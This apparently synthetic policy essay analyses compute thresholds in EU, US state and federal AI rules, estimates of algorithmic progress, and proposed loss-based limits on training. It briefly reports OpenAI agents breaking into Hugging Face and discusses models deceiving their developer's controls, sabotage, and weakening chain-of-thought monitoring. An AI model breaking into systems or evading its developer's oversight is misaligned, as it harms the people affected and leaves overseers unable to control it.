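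Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^26. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to improve the larger model without reaching a third of its training compute, although a model the company trained from scratch with a ninth of that 10^26 FLOP would be above the EU threshold.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for companies that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the 10^27 model, a company that doesn't know the original compute would face a threshold a hundred times lower than a company that does.

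The one-third rule is the only part of the EU system that measures growth from one model to another. It applies to modifications by other companies and sets a single threshold, a 1.33x increase in total compute. The fine-tuning techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied fall far below that threshold, and most took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

### When EU providers have to test

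The Act requires evaluations but doesn't list them or give a schedule. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which most of the relevant providers have signed. A provider that signs must complete a full assessment of systemic risk before it puts a model on the EU market.

The provider must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. It chooses these points and has to justify them in its safety framework. The code suggests basing them on time, training compute, development stages, wider user access, the compute used to run the model, or new tools the model can use.

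The code doesn't specify a minimum interval, so a provider could commit to testing at every tenfold increase in compute, at every twofold increase, or on a calendar schedule, regardless of compute. The AI Office can question a weak choice.

The code does contain a gate, since a signatory must define levels of systemic risk, at least partly in terms of capabilities, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company makes that judgment first, as under Anthropic's policy, but in the EU a regulator can challenge it and restrict the model.

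### The state laws

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unlike the EU guidelines, the law doesn't mention generating synthetic data. A developer that has started training a model has duties under the law if it intends to exceed the threshold, even before the run reaches it.

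The main testing duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards follow, and how they review those assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify any test or passing score. It covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

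When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the part that outside evaluators played. It may publish this on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. For models in internal use, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

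Developers with less revenue have far fewer legal duties. They have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. A new company with rich investors and few customers could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP without having to publish a risk assessment.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amended law does not include the ban. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, published by the law firm Wiley.

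The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's compute threshold, counting rule and revenue limit. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can write further rules and require more reporting. The Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of January 1, 2027.

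Illinois joined them on July 6, 2026, with a law that uses the same 10^26 threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, rather than retesting the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all of them.

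### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there is little public evidence yet about how well it works. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the summaries will be the public's main source of official information about them.

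Some basic choices are also still open. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include among these which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. They support the law's approach, which lets companies design their own risk management and gives the government ways to check their claims. But they think California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

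The second concern is justified, because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the loss-of-control category would not have covered the attack. The deception category might have, depending on what the agents did to OpenAI's controls.

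By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third as long as developers supply the figures themselves.

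### Federal testing in the United States

Executive Order 14110 was the first US measure to use a threshold of 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the theory that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology. A January 2025 export rule also used 10^26, to control exports of closed models' weights. The Trump administration revoked the executive order that month and announced in May that it would rescind the export rule.

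The administration took a different approach on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline. The tests are supposed to happen before a model's wide release.

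The order also called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic thought a full round of testing should take about 30 days, but the government may get less time because 30 days is the maximum.

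The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the US now has a licensing system in practice.

This is the strongest gate any government has imposed, because it took models away from customers. It is also the hardest to plan for, because a developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commerce Department will object to a model, as it can with whether a training run will pass 10^26 FLOP.

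None of the 2026 measures is known to use compute as a criterion. Public accounts describe the affected models only as the most advanced, and the June 12 action concerned two models from one company. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't rule out an unpublished compute criterion.

### How many models the lines catch

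Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models each law covers. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold over the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold*). There is no complete count of models above 10^26 FLOP.

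Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals for the end of 2028, with 90 percent intervals:

| Line | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

In one forecast, the number of new models above a fixed compute threshold rises each year. A law that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast.

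Raising a fixed compute threshold only delays when developers reach it. If the EU moved its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a developer now training with 10^25 FLOP would reach it in about a year and a half at the rate training compute grew up to 2024.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to do so, but that it had not committed to a change. The Commission can act through secondary legislation, while California's department can only make a recommendation to the state legislature. Either threshold can cover the right number of models and still miss some of the riskiest ones.

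### A model at 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model using 10^27 FLOP, at a constant 10^25 FLOP a day for 100 days. The run passes the EU threshold at the end of the first day and the states' threshold at the end of the tenth. Over the remaining 90 days, its compute grows another tenfold without reaching another legal threshold.

Even crossing the two thresholds changes little, because the company's duties depend on how much compute it planned to use. It had to notify the Commission soon after making its estimate, and California law classed it as a frontier developer once training began. It must assess the model's systemic risks before releasing it in the EU, and publish its report by the day of release in California. The same duties would apply to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

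The duties also don't depend on how much more compute a company used than for its last model. A company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP owes the same duties whether its last model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a doubling, or 10^25, a hundredfold increase. The EU gives some weight to how far a model is above the threshold, but only when a provider contests the model's classification. A provider would have a hard time contesting it for a model at a hundred times the threshold.

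These laws therefore set the compute threshold at which duties begin, and let each company decide how much compute it can add between tests above that threshold. A company could make tests at set compute multiples legally enforceable by writing them into its own framework, since California and New York require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It could also remove this requirement later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both dropped their compute multiples by mid-2026, so neither is bound to one in this way.

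The penalties for breaking such a promise also differ greatly. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million, so the larger fine is less than half a percent of that. In the EU, a company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

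## Whether compute tracks risk as algorithms improve

A fixed compute threshold doesn't adjust as developers find better algorithms and data. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same compute two years ago, and a developer can match the older model with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range in which the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

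### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, training a model with the same ability will take 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
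| 10x | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Training a model with this ability today takes as much compute as the US state threshold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, it would still be slightly above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after two years. It would reach the EU threshold after one year if the factor were 10, and after about seven months if it were 60.

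Cheaper hardware further reduces the cost of matching a model's abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3x a year. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. With cheaper hardware and better algorithms, matching the abilities of a model trained at that scale two years later would cost about $4.6 million if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, $410,000 at 10x and $12,000 at 60x. Many small companies could afford the first sum, and many individuals could afford the last.

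Better algorithms also weaken a gate that tests at each tenfold increase in raw compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about 5x a year, so a tenfold increase takes 17 months. In that time, effective compute grows 48-fold if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and about 270-fold if it improves 10x a year.

### Where the estimates come from

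*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It compares 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and fits a scaling law in which parameters and training data count for more in later years. A model from year Y with N parameters counts as having N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. Training data have a separate rate. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add up to the rate for compute.

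"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8x efficiency gain per year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x per year. But the formula behind this estimate assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate can attribute the effect of one to the other.

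Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for which improvements drove this trend. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and removed newer features one at a time. Most features gave a gain of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7x advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured advantage was 7.9x.

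They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Chinchilla introduced, both of which help more at larger scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

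Their result implies that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which applies only some of the parameters to each token. Such models appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency over an LSTM every year as developers scale them up, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2x. A regulator estimating how fast a compute threshold erodes should therefore use as a baseline the methods that developers near the threshold already have.

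Patel and Han (2026) ran the most recent experiment, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data accounted for a 12x gain in efficiency and better models for 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year.

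A run of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth the size of one at the US state threshold, and Patel and Han warn that the split may differ for large models. Small models benefit greatly from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb more mediocre text. Filtering too heavily would force developers of large models to repeat the same data many times. Many improvements also made very large runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, and experiments with small runs can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data (text written by other models).

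The 60x figure comes from a different method, used in Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median line showed the compute needed to reach a given level falling 16x a year. The average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was 57x a year, which he rounded to 60x. His overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

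As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the other, was more capable even though Alibaba had trained it with about a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 40-fold a year.

These lines often depend on very few models. One of Scher's fell by a factor of 30,000 a year and another by a factor of only 2.1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used a similar method to check its main results, gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

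A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result was mostly due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute relative to their ability. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell only to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim but raised other problems that Scher accepted as limitations. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason for longer, so some of the reduction in training compute comes from using more compute on each answer.

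Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by Anson Ho (2026), reviews most of this evidence. His best guess is 10x a year for all of training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He says his estimate might change from day to day.

| Source | Evidence | Years | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, pretraining only | 2019–2025 | 1.9x (calculated from their totals) |
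| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs, extrapolated; pretraining only | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 models; pretraining only | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores; some post-training | Recent models | 6x |
| Epoch AI | Judgment based on earlier estimates; all training | Recent models | 10x |
| Scher | Benchmark scores; some post-training and distillation | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

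Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The three lowest figures cover only pretraining, while the higher ones include at least some gains from post-training. Scher also included models that learned from stronger models, which can save a lot of compute. For a gate, 3x a year is a reasonable cautious estimate of pretraining improvement. The 10x estimate has weaker evidence but covers more of what makes current models capable. The 60x figure is best treated as a possible rate for followers during unusually rapid change.

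Algorithmic progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate fairly early. If AI doubled the pace, a yearly gain of 3x would become 9x, and 10x would become 100x. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a smaller speedup. If most gains appear only at large scale, researchers need large training runs to find and use them, however many AI assistants they have. Better data may be an exception, since automated researchers could test many datasets in small runs.

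### Leaders and followers

Scher distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to abilities no model has had before. His 16x and 60x figures measure only catch-up progress.

Followers know that a new ability is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train on text that the leader's model wrote. Leaders have no stronger model to learn from, but they usually reach new abilities first because they combine their own better methods with far more compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a follower with a constant budget of one hundredth of the leader's current compute would match the leader's current model after about 4.2 years. This would take two years at 10x a year or 13 months at 60x, and the leader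 would have a more capable model by then.

Some risks are greatest at the frontier, including AI that takes over AI research, systems capable enough to sabotage their developer, and dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Only a few companies can create these risks at any given time, and they are usually the ones doing the largest training runs. A compute threshold can therefore rise with the frontier and still cover these risks.

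Other risks grow as more people gain access to an ability. A model that can help a novice make a known weapon will be about as dangerous next year as it is today, unless defenses improve, but many more developers will be able to train one. The same applies to models that can carry out routine cyberattacks. Ho worries that soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. A compute threshold has to fall over time to cover this kind of risk.

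OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can exploit unknown flaws in major software shows how the two kinds of risk connect. If training the model had taken 10^27 FLOP (a figure chosen for illustration), followers whose training efficiency improved tenfold a year could train a similar model below the state thresholds after one year and below the EU threshold after two. The leader's test result therefore gives governments and software makers some warning, so they can fix flaws before many other groups have the same ability.

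Most people who want an ability that existing models already have won't train a model. They can pay to use one, and prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by 5x to 10x a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall in AI prices at 13x a year. They can also download a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A training threshold has no effect on someone who downloads a finished model, so the decision to release its weights needs its own gate.

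Barnett describes two stages in which better algorithms would weaken a proposed international ban on training above a set amount of compute. First, developers can train dangerous models below the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Later, developers can train such models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

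One A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in about eight years at 3x a year, four years at 10x, or a little over two years at 60x. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress would slow as the compute needed falls. They found that improvements since 2012 might have raised efficiency only 20x at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360x at the scale of notable models in 2023. Learning from a stronger model might make up some of the difference.

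### What a pretraining count misses

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. They argue that compute has since become a worse guide to a model's ability, because developers now use it in more ways and get very different returns from each.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it assumes is the same model after training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on a math test, probably with less than 10 percent more training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a math contest from 10 to 71 percent with about a fifth of the compute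 used in pretraining.

EU and state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give each operation equal weight, so a 10 percent increase in compute looks minor even if it greatly changes what a model can do. This mismatch between compute and capability probably grew as developers used more compute for this stage. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was increasing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a stage that began at 10 percent of pretraining compute would equal it within half a year.

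Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which grows with longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Scher doubts that the cost of running a model does much to prevent serious harm, and cites a study in which an AI system developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford a lot of extra reasoning at that price, although harder targets would cost more.

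In distillation, a small "student" model's training compute gives little indication of its ability, because most of the compute behind that ability went into training the larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A student normally can't get far ahead of its teacher, so the problem mainly concerns models that match or trail existing ones. If the teacher was fully tested, regulators would at least know roughly which abilities its students might have. They would still need to test the students, whose developers may have removed the teacher's safeguards.

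Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its small phi-4 model. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and the compute count doesn't reflect the quality of the text.

Small specialized models are a different problem, because they may need little compute of any kind. The US executive order of 2023 tried to address this by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found that one protein model was already six times above that threshold without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones. Hooker also found that, because the rule applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, a developer could avoid it by making just over half of the training data something else.

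### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Hooker's essay makes the most detailed case against compute thresholds, calling the current versions "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One argument is that small models have improved so quickly that size is a poor guide to ability. On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

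These comparisons show that better methods can make up for a model's smaller size, but they're weaker evidence that better methods can make up for less compute. Training a small model on a lot of data can take as much compute as training a large one on less, so some of the small models may be better partly because developers used more compute per parameter.

Hooker also argues that nobody has justified the specific thresholds. Neither the EU nor the US government explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers can't predict well enough which abilities will appear at which scale, a claim the forecasting studies described earlier mostly support. A compute count also ignores whether a developer has made a model safer, so two models trained with the same compute get the same classification even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

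Another objection is that companies will manipulate any number the law makes a target. For example, a company could combine several models that each fall below the threshold into one product, and in 2024 the rules didn't specify how to count them. The EU's 2025 guidelines answered some of these questions about counting but exempt distillation. Hooker also complained that the thresholds covered almost no existing models and so distracted from present harms, though the EU threshold no longer covers so few.

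Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds. They argue that compute can be imperfect and still useful as a first filter for deciding which models to test. They acknowledge that better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective, but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Whether the change is gradual enough depends on how fast governments act. New York's AI law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed the original bill. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls about fivefold if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and about 32-fold if it improves 10x a year. A legislature could keep up with 3x by revising the threshold every year or two, but at 10x an agency would need the power to change it without new legislation.

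Heim and Koessler are right that a first filter doesn't have to measure danger precisely. If it selects a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests. But if it misses a dangerous model, later tests can't correct the error, because nobody has to run them. Hooker's examples of capable small models are therefore a good reason to add a second way of selecting models. They are a weaker reason to stop using compute to select the largest training runs, where new abilities are still most likely to appear.

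*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a position between the two. It describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value. That flexibility matters because no single compute threshold can correct for distillation or long reasoning at inference time.

### Comparing the repairs

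The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To still cover models of the same ability after two years, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^24 if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, or to 10^23 if it improves 10x a year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so a threshold that low would cover many universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler therefore also see reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models just above it are harmless.

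Barnett doubts that lowering the threshold would be enough for governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would probably also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work but would have trouble ruling out a secret government program. Restrictions on human researchers would also do little once AI systems could do the research.

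A second fix is to tie the threshold to the current frontier. Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. This keeps the threshold relevant as models improve. But the number of models to examine grows with the number released, from 50 to 100 if developers release 1,000 in a year to between 500 and 1,000 if they release 10,000. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would rank high enough to be examined.

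Covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would keep the number of covered models steadier, but it would miss developers who reach the same abilities later with less compute. If the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP today and runs grow 5x a year, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would by then need 1.1 × 10^25, less than a two-hundredth of the new threshold.

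Adding capability tests is a more direct way to catch capable small models. A regulator could require quick automated tests for models well below the main threshold and a full assessment for any that do well. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. But capability tests can't be run before training, and they are easier to game than a compute count. Testing would also be expensive if hundreds of developers had to do it.

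A fourth fix is to regulate the company instead of the model, which Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers mention as a way to avoid arguments over which compute to count. A company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI computing would have to test all its advanced models, including distilled ones and those used internally. Unlike California's revenue limit, a spending limit would cover a new company with rich investors and few customers. But it would not cover a small group that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

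| Repair | Covers leaders | Covers followers | Developer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Yes | Yes, if it falls fast enough | Yes |
| Tie it to the largest run | Yes | Poorly | Mostly |
| Add capability tests | Yes | Yes, if they have to run the tests | No |
| Regulate by company spending | Yes | Poorly | Yes |

Because leaders and followers pose different risks, a regulator needs separate triggers for them. Company spending or closeness to the largest training run could determine which developers must run the full set of expensive tests at each tenfold increase in compute. The regulator could base the trigger for followers on what those tests find. If a leader's model crossed a capability threshold at 10^27 FLOP, the regulator would require quick tests of that capability for any model trained with at least that much compute, and would lower this second compute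 threshold tenfold each year. If algorithmic efficiency improved only 3x a year, some developers would run a quick test they didn't need, which is a smaller mistake than letting a dangerous model go untested.

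## Gating on loss, capability scores or research compute instead

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, even though some advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). If US states count compute as he did, those models fall below the thresholds in their laws. Several proposals from November and December would instead gate on a model's pretraining loss, its score on a capability index, or the share of a company's compute that goes into research.

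### OpenAI's proposal for shared loss limits

On November 22, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of its training data, so a model can't do well by remembering it.

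The chart gives the loss as log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.17 at four points in a program. The errors, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 1.77. Their average, 0.70, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.70, or about 2, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

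GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open math problems at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

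He also expects current ways of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of tests. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he therefore proposes that developers not cross the first limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and that they then set further limits. He wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for holes in the safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model.

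An important advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that it adjusts automatically as algorithms improve. On Microsoft's fitted curve, a company reaches a loss of 0.780 with 10^26 FLOP. With methods ten times as efficient, it would need only 10^25. A loss limit of 0.780 would stop the company in both cases, but a compute threshold of 10^26 would stop it only in the first.

The evidence for the 0.68 to 0.70 range is much weaker. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. The forecasting studies described earlier support this, since developers usually learn where an ability appears only after a model has it. A limit at 0.70 is therefore a reasonable place to stop and test, but not an estimate of where danger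 begins.

We also don't know how much effective compute the range represents. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code falls toward its floor as quickly as Microsoft's does. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 14 times as much effective compute, which is more than the tenfold increase that a compute gate might allow. If the floor is 0.50, the same step takes 4.4 times as much, which is close to Anthropic's old 4x interval.

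Pachocki lists four challenges: the unknown floor, the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a direct link to evaluations that people can act on, and advances outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

### Why loss began to fall faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots OpenAI's figures for 13 models and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the speedup could be fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits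 the trend.

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have applied the improvements from that research in larger runs, using computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact.

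If gw is right, loss has recently been falling faster than the underlying trend. It fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the two slow years and the nine months from February to November 2026. At that rate, it would take about a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

The chart is consistent with this account. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the recent fall in loss as evidence that pretraining can still deliver gains. Mowshowitz also sees the data as another sign that AI progress is accelerating. If AI is causing this by helping with research, the fast pace could continue, and a company would have only months to prepare for each new limit.

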